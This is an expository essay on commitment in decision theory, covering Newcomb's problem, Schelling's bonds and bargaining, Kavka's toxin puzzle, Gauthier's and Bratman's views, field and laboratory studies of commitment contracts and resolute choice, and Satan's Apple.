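Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, finds a gap in Elga's argument instead. The proof uses the same probabilities for both problems, but the prizes differ. Learning the prizes can change how likely the agent thinks she is to raise her hand, and with it her beliefs about the past and the laws. If her probabilities shift before she acts, the chain of inequalities no longer connects the two problems. The idea is plausible for an agent who knows how she tends to decide, though it means giving up the separation between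 what she believes and what she wants.

### When the predictor is only probably right

Leong set chance aside. If chance plays a role, the past may make an agent only 99% likely to take one box, which is weaker than being committed to doing so, even in his broad sense.

Ahmed's argument still works after the change. In a second version of the bet, raising her hand pays Suzie $3 if a proposition Q about the distant past is true and costs her $1 if it is false. Lowering it pays $1 if Q is true and costs $3 if it is false. The laws make it 80% likely that Q is false if she raises her hand and that Q is true if she lowers it. CDT still recommends raising it, because that is $2 better whether or not Q is true. But hand-raisers lose 20 cents on average, while hand-lowerers gain 20 cents. Kment's rule now gives the same recommendation as CDT, because the past and the laws permit both acts. Anyone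 who thought that Suzie should obviously lower her hand in the first version will probably think so here too, which counts against a rule that departs from CDT only when the act is fully determined.

The difference between Ruth and Joan also matters to a fallible predictor, because an act is easier to forecast from partial information if the agent would still perform it when the circumstances changed slightly. Sobel's psychologist, who studies childhoods and inkblots, might well discover that Ruth never takes money from strangers, but he is unlikely to know when Joan's bus will arrive. The ordinary sense of commitment is therefore useful to a fallible predictor, though a perfect one can ignore it.

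But a predictor can be highly accurate without learning anything about the individual. Fusco quotes Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, which was that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting two-boxing. Even someone as steadfast as Ruth would then open an empty box. Fusco rules this out by requiring the predictor to be reliable about one-boxers as well as two-boxers, which the usual expected-value calculation for one-boxing also assumes.

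## How do outside consequences bind an agent?

Someone who would take both boxes if free to choose can arrange beforehand either to face a penalty that outweighs the gain from taking both or to be unable to take both. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of both kinds of arrangement in the 1950s, while studying how people bargain. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that power over an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

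His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer gains little by announcing that $16,000 is his limit, since the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would refuse. If the seller can see the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the buyer gets the house for $16,000 and keeps his $5,000.

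The bet changes the buyer's payoffs. He could instead remove the option of paying more by sending an agent whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent can't agree to pay $17,000, even if he thinks it's a good deal. Similarly, a time lock on a bank vault makes it pointless to threaten the manager, because he can't open the vault early.

Jon Elster used Ulysses at the mast as his model of someone who binds himself by removing options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites him in presenting this as the more extreme strategy, for people who doubt that incentives will be enough to control their later selves. Ulysses had good reason to doubt it, since a fine is unlikely to deter a man who is ready to steer onto the rocks to hear the Sirens' song. But a fine, unlike ropes, leaves a way out if circumstances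 change.

### How large must the penalty be?

A penalty binds an agent only if it exceeds what the agent would gain by backing out, as the contract with the $500 fine showed. Game theorists tend to define commitment the same way, according to LessWrong's entry on it. Schelling's buyer values the house at $20,000, so he gains almost $4,000 if he pays slightly more than $16,000. A forfeit of $5,000 is therefore enough to bind him, but one of $3,000 would not be.

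In Newcomb's problem, backing out gains the agent exactly $1,000. Suppose an agent who follows CDT posts a $2,000 bond before the prediction. The holder will return the money if the agent takes one box and keep it if the agent takes both. The possible results, counting the loss of the bond, are:

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes, no bond | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
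| Both boxes, bond forfeited | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

With the bond, taking both boxes pays $1,000 less than taking only one, whether or not the million is there. The dominance argument now favours taking one box, so the agent will do that. An accurate predictor foresees this and puts the million in. The agent collects the million and gets the $2,000 back, so the arrangement costs it only the temporary use of $2,000.

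The power to bind itself is worth far more than that to the agent, up to $979,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. Outside incentives make the problem so easy that the philosopher Gregory Kavka ruled them out in his toxin puzzle, which asks whether an agent can commit itself by intention alone.

Any bond above $1,000 would do if the holder were certain to keep the money when the agent took both boxes. If the agent thinks the holder will do so only with probability *e*, a bond of size *F* binds it when

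*e* × *F* > $1,000

A $2,000 bond therefore needs a better than even chance of enforcement, while a $50,000 bond needs only a 2% chance. A larger bond costs no more if the agent never forfeits it. Schelling likewise observed that a threat large enough to succeed is never carried out, so it can be "too large" only if its size makes people doubt it. This reasoning assumes that nobody makes a mistake. An agent who might absent-mindedly take both boxes has a reason to keep the bond small.

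The penalty is the difference between what happens if the agent takes both boxes and what happens if it takes one. A dishonest holder who plans to keep the $2,000 whichever it does imposes no penalty. If the agent knows this, it will take both boxes, because the money is already lost.

### The order of moves

The same CDT agent would refuse to post the bond after the prediction, even though it would get the deposit back. By then the bond can't affect what is in the box, and would only make the agent leave the $1,000 behind.

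A small doubt about the timing reverses this advice. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the prediction's still being to come. In that case the bond is worth $979,000 to it, and otherwise the bond costs it $1,000. It should post the bond if

*p* × $979,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000

which holds once *p* exceeds about 0.1%.

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, derives a similar threshold from a game without any bond. The predictor first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The agent then chooses without seeing the contents, believing with probability *p* that the predictor will observe the choice and get a chance to revise them. The predictor cares only about being right. If it does get a second move, it will therefore put the million in for an agent who took one box and remove it for an agent who took both. Write *x* for the amount that the predictor put in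 at first:

One box: (1 − *p*)*x* + *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − *p*)*x* + $1,000

The first term is the same in both lines, so the agent's choice does not depend on what is already in the box. The agent should take one box if *p* is at least 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). A predictor who knows *p* can work this out too, so in equilibrium it is right every time, even without a track record or the ability to read minds.

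Weber presents this as a resolution of the paradox, but the usual puzzle stipulates that *p* is zero, and in that case Weber's agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A defender of CDT can accept the whole analysis. The analysis does explain why some people feel drawn to one box when they first hear the story, since someone who suspects even slightly that the box could still change has an ordinary causal reason to forgo the $1,000.

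In the game, the predictor can be committed as well as the agent. When *p* is zero, the predictor irrevocably fixes the contents before the agent moves. When *p* is one, the agent in effect moves first. Weber notes that the agent benefits from the predictor's inability to commit. A bond posted in time gives an agent the same advantage in the standard problem, because the predictor has to respond to it.

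Schelling imagined a culture in which anyone who adds "cross my heart" to an offer is absolutely bound by it. The first person to make a firm offer wins, because the other can then only accept or refuse it and gains little from being able to make a binding offer too. If the two bargain by letter, though, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, which leaves them bound to incompatible prices and prevents a sale.

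Governments can face a problem like Newcomb's, with the public as predictor. Weber describes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a government decides whether to expand the money supply:

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government expands | More employment (best) | Inflation (third) |
| Government does not expand | No change (second) | Recession (worst) |

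Expanding is better whatever the public expects, so a government that is free to choose will expand. The public will expect this, and the result will be inflation. If the government could bind itself before people formed their expectations, it could get the second-best outcome instead. A law against expansion might achieve this if the legislature could not quickly repeal it. Schelling noticed the same advantage in trade talks, where a government's negotiators can hold firm if a law fixes their position and Congress will not meet in time to change it.

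### Threats that nobody would carry out

A penalty binds an agent only if somebody will actually impose it. Schelling was especially interested in threats that would hurt whoever made them, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The union doesn't want to strike, even if the employer refuses, but it wants to be committed to striking because the employer may then give in.

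Game theorists call a threat noncredible if the party making it would not want to carry it out when the time came. To exclude such threats, Weber requires subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be the best available from every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

In Weber's game, the predictor could threaten to leave the box empty whatever the agent does. An agent who believed this would take both boxes, and the predictor would be right. But if the agent took one box anyway and the predictor got its second move, the predictor would fill the box to avoid a mistake, so the threat isn't credible.

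The predictor needs this empty threat only against risk-seeking agents with a middling value of *p*. An extra $1,000 is worth more to such an agent when added to a million than when added to nothing. The agent therefore takes both boxes if it expects the million to be there and one box if it expects the box to be empty. So the predictor can't guarantee a correct prediction either by putting the million in the box or by leaving it empty.

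The holder of the agent's $2,000 does not have this difficulty, because keeping the money is profitable. A problem arises if the agent offers the holder something better.

### Buying one's way out

Suppose the agent posts the bond before the predictor makes its forecast and fills the box or leaves it empty. Once the contents are fixed, the agent would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes if the bond were cancelled. The holder expects to return the $2,000 and make nothing, so the agent offers the holder $400 to cancel the bond. If the holder accepts, the holder gains $400 and the agent ends up $600 better off than if it had taken one box.

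A good predictor would foresee this deal and leave the opaque box empty. The agent would then pay $400 to be released from the bond, collect $1,000 from the clear box and end up with $600, less than it would have made with no bond.

Schelling saw that his house buyer's bet had the same weakness. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell the house for $16,000 otherwise. The third party would collect nothing at that price, so it does better to accept. Schelling attributed this to the fact that most contractual penalties only transfer money from one person to another, which gives the parties something to share if they cancel the contract. If all of them can negotiate together, the bet doesn't change the bargaining.

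He suggested making bets with so many people that it would be too expensive to negotiate with them all, or dealing with a firm whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. An agent facing Newcomb's problem might use such a firm as its bondholder. The firm would turn down the $400 because word of the deal would cost it more than that in future business. The agent's commitment then depends on the firm's own commitment not to renegotiate.

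Removing an option doesn't always bind an agent, because whoever removed it can usually restore it. Ulysses foresaw that he would beg his companions to untie him, so he told them beforehand to resist his attempts to get free. A time lock is safer in this respect because there is nobody to persuade. Likewise, the agent could put its $2,000 in a machine that shreds the money if the agent takes both boxes, as long as nobody, including the agent, can switch the machine off.

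### Commitment contracts in practice

Economists have run many trials of commitment contracts with people who are fighting temptation. The trials provide evidence on how well penalties and restrictions hold people to their plans. They provide no direct evidence about predictors, since nobody in them acts in advance on a forecast of what a participant will do.

Temptation makes it hard to set the right penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how people may prefer a large later reward to a small earlier one while both are far away, but reverse that preference when the small reward is close. A saver or smoker who signs a contract has to guess how strong the temptation will be, whereas an agent facing Newcomb's predictor knows that the penalty must exceed $1,000.

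In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested an arrangement that removes an option. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and 1,777 of its current or former clients. The bank offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. Clients could withdraw early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and they had to provide documents as proof.

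Of the 710 people, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in a control group that received no visit. This difference was about 81% of their starting savings, though the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. A third group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. The average gain relative to this group was smaller and not statistically significant, although clients assigned to receive the offer were more likely to have increased their savings by any amount.

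The restriction applied only to withdrawals, so someone who deposited the minimum of 100 pesos and then stopped had still kept the agreement. Half of the new accounts never held more than that opening deposit. However, 110 of the accounts with a target date had matured within the year, and the owners of 109 left the money in the account.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tried a penalty instead, with 2,000 smokers and the same bank. Smokers who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Only 83 (11%) of the 781 smokers offered the account signed up. They staked about 550 pesos on average, roughly what six months of cigarettes cost them.

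The researchers gave everyone they could find a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at risk. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how people who took no test are counted. That is a large effect for smoking, since only about 9% to 15% of the control group had stopped. The researchers disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that sells commitment contracts online, and that Zinman advised it.

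Even so, 54 of the 83 signers failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Those who passed had staked almost four times as much on average as those who failed. But the smokers chose their own deposits, and the more determined ones may have staked more, so the difference doesn't show that larger penalties bind better. Of the 29 who passed, 15 failed the surprise test six months later. One woman, who worked in a bar full of smoke and free cigarettes, told an interviewer that the fear of losing her savings had kept her from smoking while the contract lasted, but she later relapsed.

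Weak penalties are a common problem. *When Commitment Fails* reports another Philippine experiment, in which savers chose their own penalty for missing an instalment and 55% defaulted. The defaulters probably knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too small to hold them. People do show interest in savings products of this kind. J-PAL (2021), a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, reviewed 21 of them and found that more than 20% of the people offered each one opened an account, though they did not always use it.

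More recently, *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) compared a penalty with an ordinary appointment in a trial of 1,232 men at high risk of HIV, recruited from bars in Zomba, Malawi, where testing is free. The researchers offered some men the chance to stake $1.38, about half a day's typical income, on getting a test. They offered others an appointment at a time of their choosing, a third group both, and a control group neither.

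About half of the men who could stake money wanted to. The offer raised the testing rate by 8 percentage points, from 11% in the control group, but 64% of the men who staked money without an appointment lost it. That is close to the 65% average that Derksen and colleagues found across trials of financial commitments to healthier behaviour.

The appointments raised testing by 16 points, twice as much, though nobody lost money by staying away. Adding the stake brought the increase only to 18 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appointments were most effective among the men who had wanted to stake money, and for them an appointment alone worked almost as well as both together. But an appointment is more than a private plan, because each man who made one got a reminder call two days beforehand and knew that someone at the clinic was expecting him.

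## Can an agent commit itself by intention alone?

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, described an offer in which the recipient can't use penalties to commit herself. An eccentric billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money will be in her bank account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. Under the contract, she can then change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

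She signs, expecting to collect the money without drinking the toxin. Then she realizes that if this is still her plan at midnight, she won't intend to drink. Perhaps she will have to drink it, which would be well worth it for a million dollars. But by ten o'clock the money will either be in her account or not, and nothing she does in the afternoon can change that. So she decides to form the intention tonight and change her mind tomorrow. That doesn't work either, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink, and at most intends to form that intention.

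Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink the toxin. But her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms forbid outside incentives, hypnosis, and arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never breaking one, and she doesn't. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

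Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly voluntary because they are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were inner commands, the agent in his toxin puzzle could issue one at midnight. But she will have no reason to drink the toxin the next day and a good reason not to, so she can't intend to drink it, or at least will find it extremely difficult. Belief is also only partly voluntary, since most people could not make themselves believe that the earth is flat, however much someone paid them.

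Kavka also concluded that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. The agent in his toxin puzzle would win a million dollars by intending to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. People usually judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational, and here those standards conflict.

If Kavka is right, it is hard to see how an agent could commit itself, just by deciding, to an act that will only make it worse off. To an agent who follows CDT, leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem is such an act.

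### The same payoffs as Newcomb's problem

Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000. The possible results are:

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Did not intend to | −$1,000 | $0 |

Not drinking is better by $1,000 whatever happened at midnight, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. Kavka's character notices the resemblance. She hopes to find that earlier recipients of the offer won the money if and only if they drank, because one-boxers rely on that kind of evidence. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has received the offer before. In another version, he reports that past winners drank less often than past losers.

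The billionaire pays for an intention held at midnight, so someone who sincerely intends to drink and later changes her mind has still earned her million under the contract. Newcomb's predictor instead forecasts the act, so a sincere resolution that won't last earns nothing.

She can also check her bank balance before she drinks. EDT then agrees with CDT, as it does when the boxes are transparent, and both recommend not drinking the toxin. Both also recommend forming the intention to drink the night before, since this would cause the billionaire to pay. But it is unclear whether she can form that intention, given that both theories recommend not drinking the next day.

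### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

We can draw the offer as a decision tree with two stages. At midnight, she either intends to drink or doesn't, and in the afternoon she either drinks or doesn't. Whether she can intend to drink depends on what she expects to do in the afternoon, and people who plan differently will fare differently.

A naive chooser adopts whatever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out. She would plan to drink the toxin, win the full $1,000,000, and then not drink it. A naive chooser would therefore do best, but Kavka's character already knows what she will want tomorrow afternoon. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, restates Kavka's argument as the claim that she cannot help taking that preference into account tonight.

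A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and adopts only plans she expects to carry out. She first considers the afternoon, sees that she will not drink then, and concludes that she can't intend to, so she gets nothing. If the billionaire allowed it, she would pay up to $999,000 for a device that forced her to drink.

A resolute chooser compares whole plans. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $999,000, and doing neither is worth nothing, so she adopts the first plan. She carries it out even though, by the afternoon, she would be better off dropping it. Her intention alone gives her the commitment that the sophisticated chooser would have had to buy.

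The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He saw the toxin case as a problem of coordination between a person's earlier and later selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen held that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, rather than always choosing the act that best serves them, and that in cases like this one, deliberating that way includes some resoluteness.

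Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a compromise called wise choice. A wise chooser works backwards from the last decision, as a sophisticated chooser does, but allows for how adopting a plan may affect what she will later be willing to do. She can count on drinking if having made the plan would move her to drink, but otherwise she is no better off than a sophisticated chooser.

Everyone can agree that resoluteness would be worth having at midnight. The dispute is whether a resolute person makes a mistake the next afternoon by drinking something that will only make her ill.

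### Gauthier's defence of drinking

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argued that she makes no mistake. He began with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where he will never meet anyone from the district. Once his own crops are in, helping the neighbour would be work with no benefit to him.

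The neighbour is good at telling when the farmer is insincere. If the farmer always chooses the act that will make his life go best from then on, he can't sincerely promise to help. Both then harvest alone, which leaves each worse off than if they had helped each other.

Gauthier thought that such a farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. He proposed judging a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, rather than by the usual standard of whether it picks out the best acts. How well life goes depends on the effects of the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well as the effects of the acts it recommends. On this view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would now have better consequences.

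Gauthier thought it rational to carry out a commitment only if the agent expects to end up better off by doing so than if it had never made the commitment. The farmer meets this condition, because harvesting with help and returning it is better for him than harvesting alone. So does the woman with the toxin, who ends up with $999,000 instead of nothing. He concluded that she should drink the toxin, and that because she can foresee this, she can intend to drink it.

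Gauthier offered a comparison to those who think drinking the toxin is mad. Just before midnight, the agent could have someone tie her to a couch and put a tube in her mouth, with a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as evidence of her intention, and she had no better means, it would surely be rational to endure an uncomfortable night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argued that it must then be rational simply to make up her mind to drink and have a comfortable night. Andreou's 2022 suggestion that outside devices may be an unnecessary detour rests on the same kind of comparison.

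The comparison shows that resolve is an easier method than the couch for anyone who has it. But if she uses the couch, she has nothing left to decide in the morning. So someone can approve of the couch and still think that a person who is free to refuse the toxin should refuse it, just as a defender of CDT can recommend binding oneself to one box.

### Assurances and failed threats

Gauthier's condition has different results for threats than for assurances. In another of his stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one of them proposes to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the whole lane decay if he does. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave the second farmer worse off than if he had never made it, because maintaining the lane alone is still better for him than having no usable lane. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and a farmer who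 understands this can't make it sincerely.

This result was embarrassing for Gauthier, who had defended nuclear deterrence in the 1980s on the ground that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. He now thought that an agent whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake, whereas the farmer learns no such thing when his assurance succeeds, since the neighbour has helped just as he hoped.

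The condition also excludes some assurances. In Gauthier's example, mutual help is worth 8 to the farmer if he is lucky, which has probability 0.8, and nothing if he is not. Working separately is worth 5. Exchanging help is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would benefit from promising it. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with nothing, which is less than if he had never given it. He can therefore promise only to help if he is lucky. The neighbour would get 10 from mutual help, 9 from working separately, and nothing if he helped and got no help in return. The conditional promise is worth only 8 to him on average, so the neighbour turns it down.

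Gauthier's remedy was to judge some commitments as parts of a policy. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. A particular act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm can rationally retaliate anyway if it is still better off than it would have been without the policy. The same reasoning allows a farmer to keep a promise that has turned out badly for him if being known to keep such promises has benefited him more than keeping this one harms him. It can't justify carrying out a threat when doing so would be so disastrous that no benefits from the policy could make up for it.

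### Can a good plan contain an irrational act?

Levy thinks that an agent can commit itself by intention alone. He considers two arguments that if it was rational to intend to drink, it is rational to drink.

One argument is that her intention was a promise to herself, which she ought to keep. Levy replies that she made this promise only to get rich and now has the money, so breaking it wrongs nobody. At most, her overall interest gives her a practical reason to keep it, but by the afternoon avoiding the pain serves that interest better. Gauthier never used the argument in this form, and he agreed that people don't owe their earlier selves what they owe others.

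The other argument, Gauthier's own, is that drinking is part of the best course of action available to the agent. An obvious objection is that intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still. Gauthier answered that this may happen, but the agent can't choose it as a course of action, because she can't plan to abandon her own plan.

Levy's main objection would still apply. On Gauthier's account, her course of action is rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative course. Levy argues that, by the same standard, the act of drinking should be rational only if it has a better outcome than not drinking, which it clearly doesn't. A rational plan can therefore include an irrational act. The fact that she might do better by believing otherwise wouldn't make that belief true.

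Levy's claim that Gauthier has no explicit argument for judging the act by the plan seems too quick. Gauthier had discussed a comparison with belief. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it, so a false belief can sometimes be useful. Levy's appeal to parity assumes that acts have a similar standard, independent of good deliberation, but Gauthier saw no reason to suppose that they do.

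Gauthier admitted that his opponents' view is consistent but objected that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, because people who deliberate that way do worse by their own standards. This won't trouble someone who, like Levy, accepts that rationality can be a handicap. Levy's criticism shows that Gauthier hasn't established that drinking is rational, but it doesn't prove that drinking is irrational. Levy also leaves open whether a person can intend to do something irrational.

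MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raises a problem for those who accept Gauthier's test, which selects the way of deliberating that makes one's life go best. Before the neighbour has helped, that may be a way that keeps promises. After the neighbour has helped, the farmer would do better with one that breaks them. If the farmer applies the test again, he will change back and refuse to help. The neighbour can foresee this, so the assurance achieves nothing.

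Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone who changed back like this would never have had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks the farmer will keep changing back as long as his desires stay the same. He proposes that the farmer change his desires, so that he cares more about keeping his word than about avoiding the labour involved. The farmer will then most want to return the help.

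For Kavka's character, this would mean coming to care more about carrying out her plan than about avoiding a day of pain. The billionaire might well count that as a forbidden trick, and few people could manage it by midnight. If she managed it, her new desire would give her a reason to drink, so she would no longer be relying on intention alone.

MacIntosh also objects to Gauthier's treatment of threats. Suppose that a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Gauthier's condition spares it a pointless retaliation that it would probably never have had to carry out, but exposes it to an attack that the threat would probably have prevented. A farmer who returns help also gives up an advantage, and MacIntosh thinks this differs only in degree from what someone whose threat has failed gives up by retaliating. Gauthier can answer that the farmer is still better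 off than if he had made no commitment, but it isn't obvious why this difference should matter to someone who rejects comparisons with the past when deciding what to do now.

### Bratman on regret

The philosopher Michael Bratman defended a more limited kind of resoluteness. He thought planners should consider how they will see things when the plan is over, and should normally not abandon a plan if they will regret having done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this no-regret condition with a case invented by Warren Quinn. A man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week, he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each step seems worth taking. If he takes them all, he will have $10 million and be in excruciating pain that he would not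 accept for any amount of money.

Suppose he plans to stop at setting 15. When he gets there, he would prefer to go up one more. But if he keeps giving in, he will end up at a setting he bitterly regrets, so Bratman's condition favours keeping to the plan. The same is true of someone who plans to save for retirement and is tempted to spend each contribution as it falls due.

Bratman's condition does not give Kavka's character a reason to drink the toxin. If she wins the money and doesn't drink, she will be a healthy millionaire the next day and have nothing to regret. Bratman therefore rejected Gauthier's view that she should drink. Nor does the condition give someone who planned to take one box in Newcomb's problem a reason to follow through, if she expects to find the million there and leave with $1,001,000 by taking both. The condition supports resisting temptation because the agent's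 later judgment then agrees with the original plan, which it does not in the toxin case.

The difference matches most people's intuitions. Philosophers widely agree that the man should stop at some point, but not that drinking the toxin is rational. Even in cases of temptation, a plan may not be essential. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman discuss someone who surfs the web instead of finishing an important memo. One more second online will never keep her from finishing, but she has to stop in time. On their view, it doesn't matter much whether she stops at a moment she planned.

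### Intending without a reason to act

Kavka and Gauthier both assume that she needs a reason to drink before she can intend to. Mele (1992) argues in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that she doesn't. In his example, Ted has discovered that an evil genius will make him drink any non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him. In the past, Ted has mistaken toxins for iced tea and drunk them while sleepwalking. When the billionaire makes him the offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to. He decides to stir it into a milkshake at 12:01 the next afternoon.

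Ted knows he has no reason to drink the toxin. But he has a reason to intend to drink it, the million-dollar reward, and nothing prevents him from forming that intention for that reason. He also knows that he never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. He will have no reason to abandon this one, because doing so wouldn't save him from the toxin. He goes to bed confident that he will drink it intentionally.

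Mele concludes that other people fail to win the money because they believe they won't even try to drink. They usually believe this because they know they will have no reason to drink, but the belief itself rules out the intention.

Ted's story is far-fetched, and his intention doesn't commit him to much. The evil genius guarantees that he will drink, so he settles only that he will do so deliberately. But Mele's diagnosis also applies to more ordinary people. Someone who has always done what she decided to do, even when it had become pointless, may not believe that she will leave the toxin alone. She could then form the intention and win the money, whether or not it is rational for her to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who fears a jinx on anyone who takes the money without drinking may also find the intention quite easy to form, though she couldn't plan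 to acquire such a fear.

### Resolute choosers in the laboratory

Economists have studied how often people keep to plans that they would no longer choose. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 71 people in Rome 27 problems, each with €40 to divide. Participants first divided the money between Left and Right, knowing the chance that each would be picked. The computer then picked one side at random, and they lost whatever was on the other. They divided the remaining money in the same way, with new chances, and a second random draw decided which part they kept. The researchers paid each person the result of one problem chosen at random.

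Someone who maximizes expected utility will want to make the same second division after the first draw as before it. But many people give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify, and this can make their preferences change between the two stages. Hey and Panaccione calculated what a moderately cautious person of this sort would do. In one problem, Left has a 60% chance at first. If Left comes up, it has a 70% chance the second time. (If Right comes up, Left has a 60% chance.)

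| Type | Puts on Left at first | Puts on Left again if Left comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | €27.25 | €20.88 |
| Naive | €27.25 | €15.05 |
| Sophisticated | €21.10 | €11.65 |
| Myopic | €20.00 | €11.04 |

The resolute and naive choosers start with the same plan, but the naive chooser drops it after the first draw. The sophisticated chooser foresees this change and puts less on Left to begin with. The myopic chooser treats the first division as if it were the last.

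The resolute pattern fitted 39 participants (55%) best, and the sophisticated pattern fitted 16 (23%). The other 16 were closest to the naive or myopic pattern. For about half of the participants, however, no type fitted significantly better than all the others. Among the 36 who could be classified with more confidence, 61% were resolute and 17% sophisticated. The published version, *Dynamic decision making* (Hey and Panaccione 2011), also reports a resolute majority.

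These results suggest that resoluteness is fairly common, which surprised the researchers because economists usually assume that people are sophisticated. But the researchers inferred participants' plans for the second stage by fitting a model to their choices, and never asked about the plans directly. Keeping to a plan for dividing €27 is also much easier than making oneself ill for a day, and no participant was paid just for having an intention.

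Other experiments have produced different proportions. Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, recorded how people valued the problems as well as what they chose. Most participants were naive or resolute, with the naive slightly outnumbering the resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

More recently, Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated the two-stage design in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* without telling participants the chances. Students in Bari estimated them from a box of flickering coloured squares. Of the 58 students who played for money, 21 (36%) were resolute, three were myopic and one was sophisticated. The other 33 (57%) behaved most like expected-utility maximizers. Among another 58 who played for hypothetical money, 14 (24%) were resolute and 39 (67%) behaved most like expected-utility maximizers. An expected-utility maximizer still prefers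 the original plan at the second stage, so most of these students may have kept to their plans without any resolve.

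## Is a decision theory at fault if its followers lose for want of binding?

An agent in Kavka's toxin puzzle who follows standard decision theory misses out on a fortune because she has no device to make her drink the toxin. One can blame either the theory or the missing device. Arntzenius and colleagues blamed the inability to bind oneself for an even worse result, in which an agent's apparently sensible choices get her expelled from the Garden of Eden.

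### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts one of the halves in half, and so on, making infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he offers them all within a minute. Eve may take any pieces she likes, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Meacham gives each piece a value to Eve equal to its size, so the first is worth 1/2, the next 1/4, and the whole apple 1, and gives expulsion a value of −10.

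Suppose that Eve can't bind herself and is sure that her choice about one piece neither influences her other choices nor gives her evidence about them. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose Eden anyway, so she might as well take the first piece. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled. Either way, the first piece leaves her better off by 1/2, so she should take it according to both EDT and CDT. The same reasoning applies to every other piece. She therefore eats the whole apple and loses Eden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and she could have worked this out before Satan made his first offer.

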